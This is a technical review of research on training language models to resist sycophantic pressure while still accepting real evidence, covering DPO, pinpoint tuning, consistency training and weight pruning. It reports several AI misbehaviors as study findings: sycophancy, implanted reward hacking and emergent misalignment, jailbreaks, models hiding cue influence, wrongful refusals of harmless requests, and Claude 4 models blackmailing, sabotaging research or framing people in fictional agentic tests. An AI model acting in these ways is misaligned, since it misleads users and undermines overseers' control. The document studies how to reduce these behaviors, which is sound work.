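On PopQA, anti-pressure training alone improved both behaviors. On EX-FEVER, it reduced yielding by 33 points and updating by about 50. Question format may explain some of this difference. A PopQA note often contains the name the model needs, which it can copy, while an EX-FEVER answer can change only by reversing from true to false or back. A model that has learned not to reverse its verdict under pressure may then fail to reverse it even when given good evidence.

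On AQuA, updating fell by 18 points when the worked solution came as a reference note and by 53 when the same text began with "I think". The baseless objections in the test also begin with "I think", so another possible cause is that the model learned to distrust that phrasing. This can't be the whole explanation, because on EX-FEVER updating fell about equally whether or not the note began with "I think".

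Across all four models, anti-pressure DPO reduced yielding in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, and updating got worse in 9 of those 12. Ma and colleagues count any decline, however small, in either version of the note, which makes the trade-off look more uniform than it was. In five of the nine cases, updating fell by more than ten points in at least one version. In the other four, the largest falls were between 1.2 and 5.2 points. TruthfulQA has only 120 test questions, and Llama-3.1-8B first gets about 67 of them wrong, so the model's 3.0-point fall there is about two questions.

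The two rates also depend on each model's first answers. Anti-pressure training lowered Llama-3.1-8B's first-answer accuracy on EX-FEVER by 7 points, which changed the set of wrong answers it could correct. A shift of that size could hardly explain a 50-point fall in updating, but it could explain some of the small changes.

The remaining four combinations all involve Qwen3-8B, where training increased yielding on every dataset, by 4.5 to 17.4 points, instead of reducing it. The paper suggests that this model was hard to improve because it started with little yielding and a lot of updating. Its yielding was low, but its average updating rate was the lowest of the four models. A good starting point would explain why there was little to gain, but not why the model got worse. SFT on the preferred responses alone reduced yielding in Qwen3-8B on three of the four datasets, so the failure may have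 more to do with DPO than with the model.

SFT did not remove the trade-off. Updating got worse in 9 of the 13 combinations in which SFT reduced yielding. Conversely, training Llama-3.1-8B only to accept evidence raised its updating with the reference note on AQuA by 15.0 points, but also increased its yielding to baseless pressure by 11.7 points.

Joint training did better. With DPO, it reduced yielding and improved both measures of updating in 9 of the 16 combinations. For Llama-3.1-8B on EX-FEVER, adding the updating examples turned a loss of about 50 points in updating into a small gain and kept most of the reduction in yielding, as the small linear model of baseless and well-founded objections would predict. But Llama-3.2-3B's updating with the reference note still fell by 24 points on EX-FEVER, and three of Qwen3-8B's four results were mixed.

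All of the evidence in these tests supports the right answer, so a model that accepted any official-sounding note would have a perfect updating rate. Joint training might move a model towards that habit. Ma and colleagues did not include the false or conflicting notes needed to test for it.

### Shared components

To look for a cause inside the models, Ma and colleagues estimated how much each neuron and each attention head (a component that carries information from earlier words in a text to later ones) contributed to the two kinds of changed answer. Depending on the model and dataset, between 38% and 90% of the 50 neurons that mattered most for yielding were also among the 50 that mattered most for updating. Two random sets of 50 would share almost none. The steering directions for the two behaviors were also broadly similar, with average cosine similarities between 0.40 and 0.84, where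 1 means identical directions.

The researchers also checked that the selected neurons and heads have a real effect. They recorded these components' activations while the model read a follow-up message, then copied the activations into a run without that message. Copying the activations of the top 5,000 components reproduced 63% to 85% of the shift in the model's preference between the right and the wrong answer.

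These similarities are weaker evidence than they appear, because the researchers calculated both directions by comparing a conversation that contains a follow-up message with one that doesn't. Both directions will therefore include anything that changes when a user sends a second message, whether or not that message contains pressure or evidence. Some of the shared neurons may also help the model choose between answers of any kind. A neutral follow-up message would have been a useful control.

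They then tried to separate the behaviors by removing from each direction the part it shares with the other. Steering counted as selective if yielding did not rise and both measures of updating improved. Removing the shared part raised the number of selective settings from 5 to 10 out of 36. The gains were small. In the only selective setting for Qwen3-8B, the model corrected about one more question with each version of the note, and yielding did not change.

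### Deference to users and to other sources

If yielding and updating share components, deference to a user may be one case of a wider tendency to adopt any claim in the prompt. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested this idea on Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two GPT-5.6 models. They took multiple-choice questions that the models could already answer, added a sentence to each endorsing a plausible wrong option, and varied who endorsed it.

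Experts, textbooks and lookup tools swayed the models far more often than users did, though users had more influence than an unnamed friend or stranger. The models also followed a source more often as the accuracy stated in the prompt rose from 20% to 50% to 90%. When the user and a more credible source endorsed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source. A simple tendency to please the user would not produce this pattern.

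The models might still have agreed with users partly because users would see the answers. Shapira and colleagues tested this by telling the models either that the user would see the answer and might reply, or that only a private grader would see it. The user's false belief influenced the answers about equally in both conditions. A separate task, in which the best choice depended on whether the user would receive the response, confirmed that the models could act on this information.

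This result counts against the idea that models tailor their answers to the person watching. It is weaker evidence about where the habit of agreeing came from, because human raters may have rewarded agreement during training, and a model that learned to agree this way could keep doing so when no user is present.

The researchers next compared how often each model adopted an answer suggested by a user and one suggested by a source described as reliable. In half of the questions, the suggested answer was right and the model's own was wrong. Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and the reliable source's 27% of the time, while Sonnet 5 did so 78% and 98% of the time. Opus 5 therefore looks much less sycophantic, but it also rejected more corrections that it should have accepted. Confidence could explain the difference between the models, because a model that is surer of its first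 answer will resist every challenge to it.

A comparison within each model avoids that problem. Shapira and colleagues added instructions warning the models against agreeing too readily with the user, and also steered the two open models away from sycophancy. Deference to reliable sources fell along with deference to users. The two reductions correlated at 0.87 among the frontier models and 0.90 among the open ones.

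Part of this link may come from how the prompts presented the evidence. Most of the "reliable sources" appeared in the user's own message, as a statement that a professor or textbook gives a certain answer. A model told to discount the user's claims might reasonably also discount the user's report of what a professor said. Ma and colleagues' notes contain facts and worked solutions, so rejecting them is harder to justify. The objection also doesn't apply to answers that came directly from a lookup tool.

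### Removing a thousand weights

Shapira and colleagues then intervened on the weights of two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They collected 512 examples in which each model had yielded to a user, and estimated how setting each weight to zero would change the loss on those responses. For a weight *w* and a loss ℓ, the estimate is

−*w* × ∂ℓ/∂*w*

This applies the earlier first-order rule to a change of −*w* in a single parameter. A large positive value means removing the weight should make the sycophantic response less likely. The researchers excluded the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions, then zeroed the 1,000 highest-scoring weights that remained, out of several billion in the model.

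After this tiny change, the share of answers that changed when a user challenged them fell from 85% to 49% in Llama and from 38% to 15% in Qwen, even though the challenges used wording that had played no part in selecting the weights. Most scores on general tests moved by only a few points, and both models could still learn the meaning of made-up labels from examples in the prompt. Zeroing 1,000 random weights of similar size and location left sycophancy almost unchanged.

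Useful updating also declined. The researchers measured it in log-odds, the logarithm of an answer's probability divided by the probability of all the other options, which can change even when the final answer doesn't. On questions Llama had got wrong, its shift towards the right answer when a reliable source named it fell by 53%, from 6.14 to 2.86. Its shift towards a wrong answer named by a user fell by only 35%, from 5.59 to 3.63. Llama therefore lost a larger share of the useful shift than of the harmful one. Qwen did better, losing 25% and 42% respectively.

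They also repeated the selection using only examples in which a model had followed a reliable source. Between 30% and 39% of the 1,000 chosen weights had also been selected for sycophancy. A selection based on plain factual recall shared about 1%, so the overlap can't simply reflect weights that the models need for answering questions. Ma and colleagues' neuron comparison lacks this control. But repeating the sycophancy selection with new examples recovered 70% to 85% of the same weights, about twice the overlap between the two behaviors. Some of the remaining weights may therefore affect sycophancy alone.

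Pruning did not consistently make the models less flattering. Llama's average score for excessive praise of users' work barely changed, and Qwen's rose from 42 to 48.

### Evidence that the behaviors are separate

Vennemeyer and colleagues steered agreement with false claims separately from agreement with true ones, which seems to contradict the idea that yielding and updating share components. In Qwen3-30B, steering towards agreement with false claims changed the rate of that behavior by an average of 16.6 percentage points across the model's layers, while agreement with true claims and praise of the user each changed by 1.0 point or less. The directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in the early layers, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, but the similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25. The model seems to represent agreement first and only later whether the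 claim is true.

The findings conflict less than they appear to, because agreeing with a true claim is different from accepting evidence. The main experiments use only questions that the model can answer correctly by itself, so when a user says that 18 − 12 is 6, the model can agree without changing its answer. Accepting evidence that its answer is wrong requires the model to change that answer because of something in the prompt, as does yielding to a false claim. In that respect, accepting evidence is more like sycophantic agreement than genuine agreement.

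The main steering results are also weaker evidence than they first seem, because a single control over how often the model agrees with users could produce the same apparently selective effects. Before steering, the model agreed with nearly every true claim and almost no false ones, so the researchers steered sycophantic agreement upwards and genuine agreement downwards. Turning a single control up would increase agreement with false claims, while agreement with true claims was already near its maximum and could barely rise. Turning it down would reduce agreement with true claims, while agreement with false ones would stay near zero.

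The nearly unrelated directions in the middle layers are evidence against a single control of this kind, as are the results of a harder test based on TruthfulQA. In that test, the unsteered model already agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of its responses, and the rates of the behaviors could rise or fall. Steering one kind of agreement changed it 4.5 times as much as the other behaviors in one case and 2.9 times as much in the other. The separation was still clear, though much smaller than in the controlled tests.

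Kelkar and colleagues tested the same worry by reducing sycophancy instead of increasing it. They used directions that other researchers had derived from general roles such as a skeptic or a judge. Steering Qwen 3 32B towards either role made it less sycophantic, and it still gave the correct fact for all eight true claims and all eight false ones. Sixteen claims are too few to rule out a modest loss, and the test measured agreement with known facts, not willingness to learn from new ones.

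If two behaviors can be steered separately, at least one intervention can change the first and leave the second mostly alone. Training won't necessarily produce such a change, because its effects depend on what the examples reward. The results of Ma and colleagues apply to DPO and SFT with particular sets of examples, and the improvement from joint training shows that other examples can lead to a better outcome.

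The pruning experiment lies between the two. It shows that weights chosen for their role in sycophancy also support useful updating. But the examples the researchers used to protect other abilities contained no cases of updating, so the procedure did nothing to protect that ability. Including such cases might have produced a more selective set of weights. The evidence therefore suggests that training only against yielding will often damage updating, although the damage is probably not inevitable.

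### Training only the components most involved

Pinpoint tuning fine-tunes only the parts of a model most responsible for a fault. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, applied it to models that apologize and abandon correct answers when a user asks "Are you sure?" To find the parts responsible, they gave the model prompts in which the user doubted its answer and replaced one attention head's output at a time with that head's output from a prompt in which the user approved. They then measured how much less likely an apology became. Only about 4% of the heads had a noticeable effect. Disabling the most important ones in Llama-2-13B reduced its rate of apologizing from nearly 100% to 18%.

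*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) similarly found that a model's changes from correct to incorrect answers came from a small set of heads in its middle layers, though it used those heads to steer the model, not to train it.

Chen and colleagues then froze the rest of the model and trained only the selected heads, 64 of them in Llama-2-13B. They compared this with SFT on the whole model and with LoRA applied throughout the network. The table gives their results for Llama-2-13B, in percent.

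| Training | Right answers kept after a challenge | Reasoning test | Arithmetic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 | 64.2 | 33.9 |
| SFT on the whole model | 84.1 | 60.9 | 25.3 |
| LoRA | 79.7 | 66.0 | 37.9 |
| Pinpoint tuning | 86.7 | 65.3 | 35.5 |
| Pinpoint tuning with LoRA | 86.2 | 66.7 | 36.9 |

Pinpoint tuning reduced sycophancy as much as full supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or more, and it avoided the damage that full SFT did to reasoning and arithmetic. The difference in damage was larger in some other models, such as Llama-2-70B, where full SFT cut the score on a programming test from 37.8% to 8.9% and pinpoint tuning cut it only to 36.6%. Pinpoint tuning also changed the models' predictions on ordinary web text less than full SFT did. For Llama-2-13B, the change was about a twentieth as large.

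LoRA preserved reasoning and arithmetic at least as well, so limiting how much the model changes may explain much of the protection, regardless of where the changes occur. The choice of heads mattered more for reducing sycophancy. When the researchers trained 64 randomly chosen heads, the model kept 74% of its right answers after a challenge, compared with 87% when they trained the selected heads.

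The improvement also barely extended beyond the kind of factual questions used in training. On survey questions where a user states an opinion, pinpoint tuning reduced Llama-2-13B's agreement only from 83.5% to 81.3%. Full SFT, which used the same training conversations, did little better.

Those conversations taught the model to keep its answer when it was right, and to apologize and revise it when it was wrong. This is more balanced than rewarding firmness alone, but the user's challenge contained no evidence in either case. To respond correctly, the model had to judge whether its first answer was right, so the training did not reward it for distinguishing good objections from empty ones.

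Chen and colleagues found that reasoning, arithmetic, programming and general knowledge stayed intact, but a model could keep all of these and still become unwilling to accept a correction. Ma and colleagues' results make that a real possibility, since on TruthfulQA between 26 and 35 of the 50 attention heads most involved in yielding were also among the 50 most involved in updating. Training only the heads behind sycophancy could therefore concentrate the change in components that a model also uses to accept evidence. Pinpoint tuning on a mixture of baseless objections and objections with evidence could test whether those heads can learn to treat the two differently.

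## Training a model to ignore biasing cues

The basic version of consistency training teaches a model to ignore a misleading cue in three steps:

1. Give the model a plain question (the clean prompt) and record its answer.
2. Add a cue to the question, such as "I think the answer is B".
3. Fine-tune the model to give the recorded answer to the question with the cue.

The developer doesn't need to know the right answers, because the targets are the model's own responses to prompts without the biasing cue. For the same reason, the training can only spread habits, good or bad, that the model already shows on those prompts.

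### Transfer from one cue to others

In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) introduced this version, called BCT, and gave the first strong evidence that training away one such fault can reduce others. They wanted to stop GPT-3.5 from inventing reasons for whatever answer the prompt favored. When asked about an oil spill, for example, the model reasoned that oil reduces the nutrients available to plants, but when the prompt favored a different answer, it argued that oil breaks down and adds nutrients.

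The researchers trained the model on only one kind of cue, a user's suggested answer. They chose the suggestion at random, so it was sometimes right. They trained a control copy of the model on its own answers to prompts without cues. They also trained both copies on ordinary instruction data to keep them good at following instructions.

The table gives each model's biased reasoning rate in percent. This is how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when a cue pointed to it than without the cue. In the rows for "Are you sure?" and answer order, it is how often the model changed its answer. The ratio is the rate after BCT divided by the original rate, calculated before rounding.

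| Cue | Original | Control | BCT | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (trained) | 23 | 16 | 3 | 0.14 |
| Same question appears earlier with a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 | 0.29 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 | 0.34 |
| Black square marks an answer | 52 | 34 | 21 | 0.41 |
| Irrelevant fact about one option | 14 | 12 | 6 | 0.42 |
| Earlier examples suggest judging bets by their outcome | 34 | 33 | 25 | 0.73 |
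| Wrong answer inserted as the model's own | 33 | 32 | 25 | 0.74 |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 | 0.89 |
| Order of two options | 51 | 48 | 49 | 0.95 |

On average, the eight untrained cues kept 63% of their original effect, compared with 88% in the control. About a third of the reduction therefore came from further training on the model's own answers.

In the table, a cue's resemblance to the trained one poorly predicts how much training weakened it. A wrong answer inserted as the model's own names an option, much as the user's suggestion did, but it kept most of its effect. The black squares name no option, yet they lost more than half of their effect. Chua and colleagues saw no obvious pattern, but they suggest reasons for the two weakest results. To resist an argument, the model has to avoid copying faulty reasoning, which is harder than ignoring a hint. Answer order adds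 no text that the model could learn to ignore.

This suggests that transfer depends less on how similar two cues look than on whether the same change in the model would fix both. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) traces the effects of several kinds of cue on multiple-choice answers to a shared set of attention heads that exist before fine-tuning. Weakening one cue's influence on these heads could therefore weaken the influence of the others.

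Varied training data also mattered. Chua and colleagues used 64 paraphrases of the user's suggestion, added a negated version and moved the cue around the prompt. When they used a single phrasing instead, cues left out of training kept 80% of their effect, only slightly better than the control. A model trained on one phrasing can learn to ignore just that phrasing, so seeing many gives it more reason to learn something general.

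Even after training on the varied data, the model's answers to differently worded versions of the same question varied slightly more than before, as did the control's. The model's accuracy on tasks that require repeating a user's mistakes also fell, from 52.4% to 45.0%, perhaps because it had learned to disregard such mistakes.

Training may also make a model less honest about cues. The targets come from prompts without a cue, so they never mention one, and a model that copies them may stop mentioning cues that influence its answers. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) avoids this by using RL to match only how often the model gives the cued answer, without constraining its reasoning. This method reduced the effect of untrained cues at least as much as BCT did, and the models remained much more likely to mention the cue.

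### Correct cues lose influence too

Chua and colleagues tested only cues that pointed to wrong answers. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, also tested cues that pointed to right answers. They trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with four kinds of consistency training and tested them on questions that the models answered wrongly without a cue. To each question they added a cue naming either the right answer or a different wrong one. Before training, the models followed each kind of cue more than half the time. After training, they followed both far less, and the two reductions differed by at most seven percentage points.

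The training data help to explain this. The cue named the right answer in 239 of the 1,213 training questions, but Gemma's uncued answer differed from it in 144 of those and Llama's in 114. In those cases, BCT trained the models to reject correct suggestions. Gupta and colleagues replaced these wrong targets with the correct answers, but this mostly weakened the whole repair.

This loss differs from the loss of rational updating because the cues contained no evidence. The model could not have known from the prompt which suggestions to trust, and ignoring an unsupported guess is often sensible. However, a correct hint from a user who knows more than the model will now help less.

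Gupta and colleagues also found weaker transfer than Chua and colleagues did. BCT barely changed how often Llama followed the five untrained kinds of cue. Gupta and colleagues placed every training cue before the question, so the weaker transfer may be another effect of less varied data. It may also be because their models were much smaller than GPT-3.5.

### Matching answers or internal activations

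BCT changes what a model writes. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared it with activation consistency training (ACT), which changes how the model processes the prompt. ACT records the model's activations on the clean prompt, then trains the model to reproduce them when the cue is present. For each layer and each piece of text that the two prompts share at the end, it reduces

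‖activation with the cue − original activation without it‖²

BCT and ACT reduced sycophancy about equally well. In four Gemma models, the share of answers that avoided the user's wrong suggestion rose by 10 to 13 percentage points with BCT and by 11 to 15 with ACT. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, it rose from 86.0% to 89.2% with BCT and to 86.7% with ACT. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, changed by at most 2.5 points. But when the researchers trained Gemini on answers written by GPT-3.5, its MMLU score fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. Much of the damage that fine-tuning can do may therefore come from whose answers the model copies.

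Irpan and colleagues also separately trained models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request to get around a model's refusals. The clean prompt was the undisguised request, and the target was the model's refusal. The table shows, in percent, how often jailbreaks succeeded and how often the models still answered two sets of harmless requests that looked harmful.

| Model | Training | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless requests answered, XSTest | Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak |
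|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 67.8 | 89.5 | 98.1 |
| | ACT | 52.2 | 81.4 | 95.2 |
| | BCT | 2.9 | 77.9 | 73.1 |
| | DPO | 3.5 | 83.7 | 63.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | None | 76.4 | 93.0 | 97.1 |
| | ACT | 56.3 | 94.2 | 100.0 |
| | BCT | 11.0 | 93.0 | 89.4 |
| | DPO | 5.6 | 86.0 | 76.2 |

BCT almost eliminated successful jailbreaks in Gemini, but it also made the model refuse about a quarter of the WildJailbreak requests it should have answered. ACT caused fewer of these wrongful refusals but was much less effective against jailbreaks. The two sets of harmless requests contain only 86 and 105 requests, so ACT's eight-point loss on XSTest amounts to seven requests. The training data contained only harmful requests, so the models saw no examples of requests they should still answer. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests would reduce wrongful refusals, much as adding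 good evidence helped in Ma and colleagues' joint training.

The side effects of BCT may also depend on its use of fixed example answers. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) had the model write its own answer to the prompt with the cue. A frozen copy that saw only the clean prompt then scored each word or part of a word, and training moved the model towards output that the copy scored higher. This lowered the average sycophancy rate from 15.4% to 8.1%, while a BCT-style version lowered it to 11.2%. It also largely avoided the BCT-style version's losses in ability, which in one case included a 28-point drop on a mathematics test.

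### Transfer between different faults

The cues that Chua and colleagues tested all push a model towards a particular answer. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) looked for transfer between less similar faults in Gemma-3-27B. Training on jailbreaks with BCT reduced sycophancy to 42% of its original rate. But training the model to stay calm when a user repeatedly rejected its answers raised the jailbreak success rate from 49% to 87%. The researchers suggest that the model learned to keep engaging under pressure, which helps with a frustrating task but is the wrong response to a dangerous request.

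They propose that consistency training transfers when two faults need the same correction and backfires when they need opposite ones. The frustration result fits this well. The jailbreak result is harder to interpret, because the same training barely changed the success rate of jailbreaks, which went from 49% to 51%. A general habit of resisting pressure should have reduced both faults. The comparison also used only one model and had no control for unrelated fine-tuning, which had accounted for some of the improvement in GPT-3.5.

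### Models that already misbehave

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, asked what happens when the model's ordinary behavior is the problem. They made 108 model organisms from seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, each with one of four implanted faults:

- reward hacking, or getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded
- emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehavior after narrow training, in this case on risky financial advice
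- a spurious correlation, in which the model rated restaurant reviews as positive if they mentioned ambiance
- sycophancy, which the researchers implanted with about 20 arithmetic problems where the model confirmed a user's correct answer

Seven consistency methods were then applied. Reward hacking fell in 111 of 175 runs and emergent misalignment in 115 of 160. The spurious correlation fell in 86 of 173 runs, no more than chance would produce, and sycophancy fell in only 43 of 174.

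The methods grouped here differ greatly. BCT and ACT compare prompts with and without a cue, as in the earlier studies. The other five choose, check or revise the model's own answers and then train it on the results. The table gives the sycophancy results. Its average changes are in percentage points and exclude the 70-billion-parameter models.

| Method | Source of the training signal | Runs in which sycophancy fell | Average change |
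|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | The most probable of three answers | 4 of 27 | +4.2 |
| Diverse decoding | The best of three answers, as ranked by another model | 11 of 26 | −1.7 |
| Multi-view | Answers that agree across formats | 6 of 27 | +4.2 |
| Self-refinement | The model's revision of its own draft | 6 of 27 | +7.8 |
| Self-rewarding | An answer with the model's own score attached | 7 of 27 | +6.0 |
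| BCT | Output on the clean prompt | 7 of 20 | +10.0 |
| ACT | Activations on the clean prompt | 2 of 20 | +18.8 |

Only the results for self-confidence and ACT remain statistically significant after correction for the 28 combinations of method and fault. The evidence that BCT increases sycophancy is weak, and diverse decoding had no clear effect. The counts group runs in which sycophancy stayed the same with runs in which it rose, so the counts alone can't show how often it rose.

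Model size may also affect the outcome. In ten runs with the largest models, reward hacking never fell, and it rose by an average of 23 points. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models may exploit tasks more coherently, but they trained each of these models with only one seed.

### When choosing the highest-scoring answer amplifies a fault

Some of these methods generate several answers, score them and train the model on the highest-scoring one. Africa and Mani prove a condition for when this makes a fault more common. If answers with higher scores are never less likely to show the fault, the highest-scoring answer is at least as likely to show it as a randomly chosen one, and generating more candidates can't reduce that likelihood. If answers with higher scores are never more likely to show the fault, the opposite holds. This is because the highest of several scores tends to be higher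 than a single score.

Suppose half of a model's answers receive a high score and half a low one. Of the high-scoring answers, 30% are sycophantic, compared with 10% of the low-scoring ones, so a random answer is sycophantic 20% of the time. With three candidates, the chance that all of them score low is 1/8, and the winner is sycophantic with probability

7/8 × 30% + 1/8 × 10% = 27.5%

With eight candidates, this rises to 29.9%. If the percentages are reversed, so that sycophancy is more common among the low-scoring answers, choosing the best of three reduces it to 12.5%. If sycophancy is equally common in both groups, selection doesn't change its rate.

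A developer can therefore estimate η from a sample of answers before training. In the experiments, though, the fault rate usually varied by less than ten points across the range of scores, so selection should have had little effect. Africa and Mani also varied the number of candidate answers when testing reward hacking in one model. A single answer, with no selection, worked best or nearly best for all three methods they tested.

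They conclude that the main cause is a shift in the training data. Even without selection, a model's own answers to a particular set of prompts can differ in style and content from its usual output. Training the models on one unselected answer per prompt reduced reward hacking in 70% of runs and emergent misalignment in 80%, though the average reduction in emergent misalignment was less than one point.

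This simple training changed sycophancy by an average of −0.7 points, while four of the five methods that choose, check or revise answers raised it by 4 to 8 points. Those extra steps may contribute to the increase, but the evidence is tentative. Only the multi-view method differed significantly from simple training in a direct comparison, and most of the methods also generated their answers with more randomness. The nearly flat η for sycophancy is further evidence that selection by score does not explain the increase.

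### Why sycophancy fell in two studies and rose in the third

Africa and Mani attribute the difference to the starting models. GPT-3.5, Gemma and Gemini usually behaved well on clean prompts, so consistency training extended that behavior to prompts with biasing cues. To ensure this for jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues kept only the requests that the model refused when they were stated plainly. The model organisms already agreed with wrong answers 78% of the time on average, so the answers they generated for training were often sycophantic too.

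This explanation fits the five methods that choose, check or revise answers, none of which removes a cue. A comparison between two versions of Llama-3.1-8B also supports it. Across those methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base model, which had only initial training, and fell by 0.2 points in the version already trained to follow instructions. A developer who fixes sycophancy first may therefore avoid most of the increase.

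This explanation works less well for BCT and ACT. Their clean prompts were plain requests for the greatest common divisor of two numbers, with no opinion for the model to agree with. The model could still have given a wrong answer or used the confirming style it had learned, but its ordinary response wasn't sycophantic in the usual sense. The BCT result may need little explanation, because it is too uncertain to contradict the earlier studies.

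The ACT results are harder to reconcile. ACT raised sycophancy by an average of 18.8 points in Africa and Mani's study but reduced it in all four Gemma models that Irpan and colleagues tested. One possible explanation is that training may have damaged Africa and Mani's models. Irpan and colleagues tried several learning rates, which set the size of each training step, and chose one that balanced lower sycophancy against accuracy. Africa and Mani used a single rate and report average MMLU scores of 28% after ACT and 26% after BCT, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Their breakdown of MMLU scores by base model doesn't match their breakdown by method, so the extent of the damage is unclear.

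Reward hacking fell by 55 points with ACT and 49 with BCT, but severe damage could explain some of this apparent success, because a model that can barely do a task can't exploit it either. Damage could also look like deference, since a model that can no longer calculate a greatest common divisor has no basis for correcting a user who gets it wrong. Testing the same models before and after ACT on arithmetic problems that don't include a user's answer would help distinguish greater deference from lost ability.

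## Why a fix may hold only in situations like the training data

When Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 to ignore a user's suggested answer, some other misleading cues lost more than half their effect and others lost almost none. Domain adaptation theory studies this situation, in which a model trained on one kind of data has to handle another. It gives an upper limit on the model's error on the new data, but that limit depends on quantities that are hard to measure for a language model.

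### A ceiling on error in a new setting

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider decisions with two options, such as keeping or changing an answer when a user objects. A rule makes this decision for every prompt, and its error is the share of prompts on which it decides wrongly. Training selects one rule, *h*, from the class of rules that the model is able to learn. If S is the training setting and T is the new one, then

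error of *h* in T ≤ error of *h* in S + ½ *d*(S, T) + λ

For a repaired model, the first term on the right is how often it still misbehaves on prompts like those in training.

Two rules may disagree on a different share of prompts in the training setting S than in the new setting T. The largest such gap for any pair of rules in the class is half the divergence *d*. For example, one rule might be "never change an answer when the user objects" and another "change it only if the user gives good evidence". If no objection in training contains evidence, the two rules never disagree there, so the training data can't favor one over the other. If 30% of the prompts in the new setting contain good evidence, the rules disagree on those prompts, and half the divergence is at least 0.30.

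The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error in S and T that any single rule could achieve. If the best rule is wrong on 1% of prompts in training and 4% in the new setting, where some of the evidence is hard to judge, then λ is 0.05.

Suppose the repaired model has an error of 0.02 in training and half the divergence is exactly 0.30. The limit is

0.02 + 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.37

The model will therefore be wrong on at most 37% of prompts in the new setting. A model that has learned to weigh evidence might be wrong on 4% of them, while one that never changes its answer would be wrong on about 30%, even though the two would have almost identical scores in training.

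The proof compares *h* with the best joint rule, *h*\*. In the new setting, T, *h* can be wrong only where *h*\* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree in T at most as often as in S, plus half the divergence. In S, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The error of *h* in T is therefore at most its error in S, plus half the divergence, plus λ, the sum of the errors of *h*\* in S and T. The full theorem adds a term for the uncertainty in estimating the divergence from a limited sample.

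A large λ means no single rule in the class works well in both settings. For example, a very simple model might detect an objection but be unable to tell whether it contains evidence. If every objection in training is baseless and every objection in the new setting is well founded, always keeping the answer is right in training and wrong in the new setting, and always changing it is the reverse. λ is then 1, so the ceiling on the error rate is at least 100% and doesn't rule out any error rate. More training examples of the same kind would not help, because the model has no way to act correctly in both settings.

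A language model can read the evidence, so it can probably learn a rule that works in both settings, which keeps λ small. But this flexibility tends to increase the other term. A larger class of rules contains more pairs, so the largest gap between them can only stay the same or grow. For the class of all rules a language model could learn, the ceiling may well be close to or above 100%.

Ben-David and colleagues also show how to estimate this kind of divergence without knowing the right answers. The researcher trains a classifier to tell inputs from the two settings apart, and the better it does, the larger the estimate. A fix can still work when the estimate is high. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a classifier separated the training prompts from three sets of test prompts with scores of 0.964 to 0.998, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet for types of harm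 that were rare in training, the rate of harmful responses fell from 29.7% to 7.5%. The classifier may have used differences in wording or topic that don't affect whether a model should refuse.

Including examples from the new setting in training reduces the largest possible gap. If these examples receive a share α of the total weight, the error in the new setting can differ from the weighted error across both settings by at most (1 − α)(½ *d* + λ). In the example, ½ *d* + λ is 0.35, so giving the new setting half the weight lowers this limit to 0.175.

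### Training on dilemmas and on advice about them

Anthropic's Claude 4 models behaved differently in chat than when they could act through software tools. Almost all of their training in harmless behavior used ordinary chat. Kutasov and colleagues believe this largely explains why the models sometimes blackmailed people in fictional tests that gave them access to email and a goal to protect.

The researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 in several ways and measured its average rate of misbehavior across three such tests, which gave it the chance to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The first dataset had about 10,000 transcripts in which the model faced a similar dilemma and avoided the misdeed.

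| Training data | Misbehavior |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with responses that reason about ethics | about 3% |
| A larger set of these, about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas, 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice, without rewriting the prompts | 2% |
| Advice, without rewriting the responses | 19% |

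To get responses with ethical reasoning, the researchers told the model to act openly, follow established rules and leave final decisions to humans, then removed this instruction before training. Both versions of the dilemma data showed the right action, but the version in which the model explained its choice worked much better. Limiting several of the datasets to exactly 8,000 transcripts gave similar results, so dataset size does not explain the difference.

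In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the model only discusses it. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how far to loosen a rule requiring human approval before automated defenses act. The model suggests ways to respond faster without giving up human control. These conversations don't resemble an AI using tools to save itself, but 3 million tokens of them reduced misbehavior as much as 85 million tokens of dilemmas that closely resembled the test. The model trained on advice also did better on a separate automated audit of many kinds of misbehavior.

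Most of the improvement came from the rewriting step. After Claude drafted each response, another copy of Claude reread the conversation alongside the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution for its models and rewrote the response to follow the constitution more closely. Without this step, the misbehavior rate was 19%, barely below the original 22%. The prompts were the same with and without the step, so the subject of the conversations alone can't explain the improvement. The experiment can't show which feature of the rewritten responses mattered, since rewriting may have made them more detailed and cautious as well as better reasoned.

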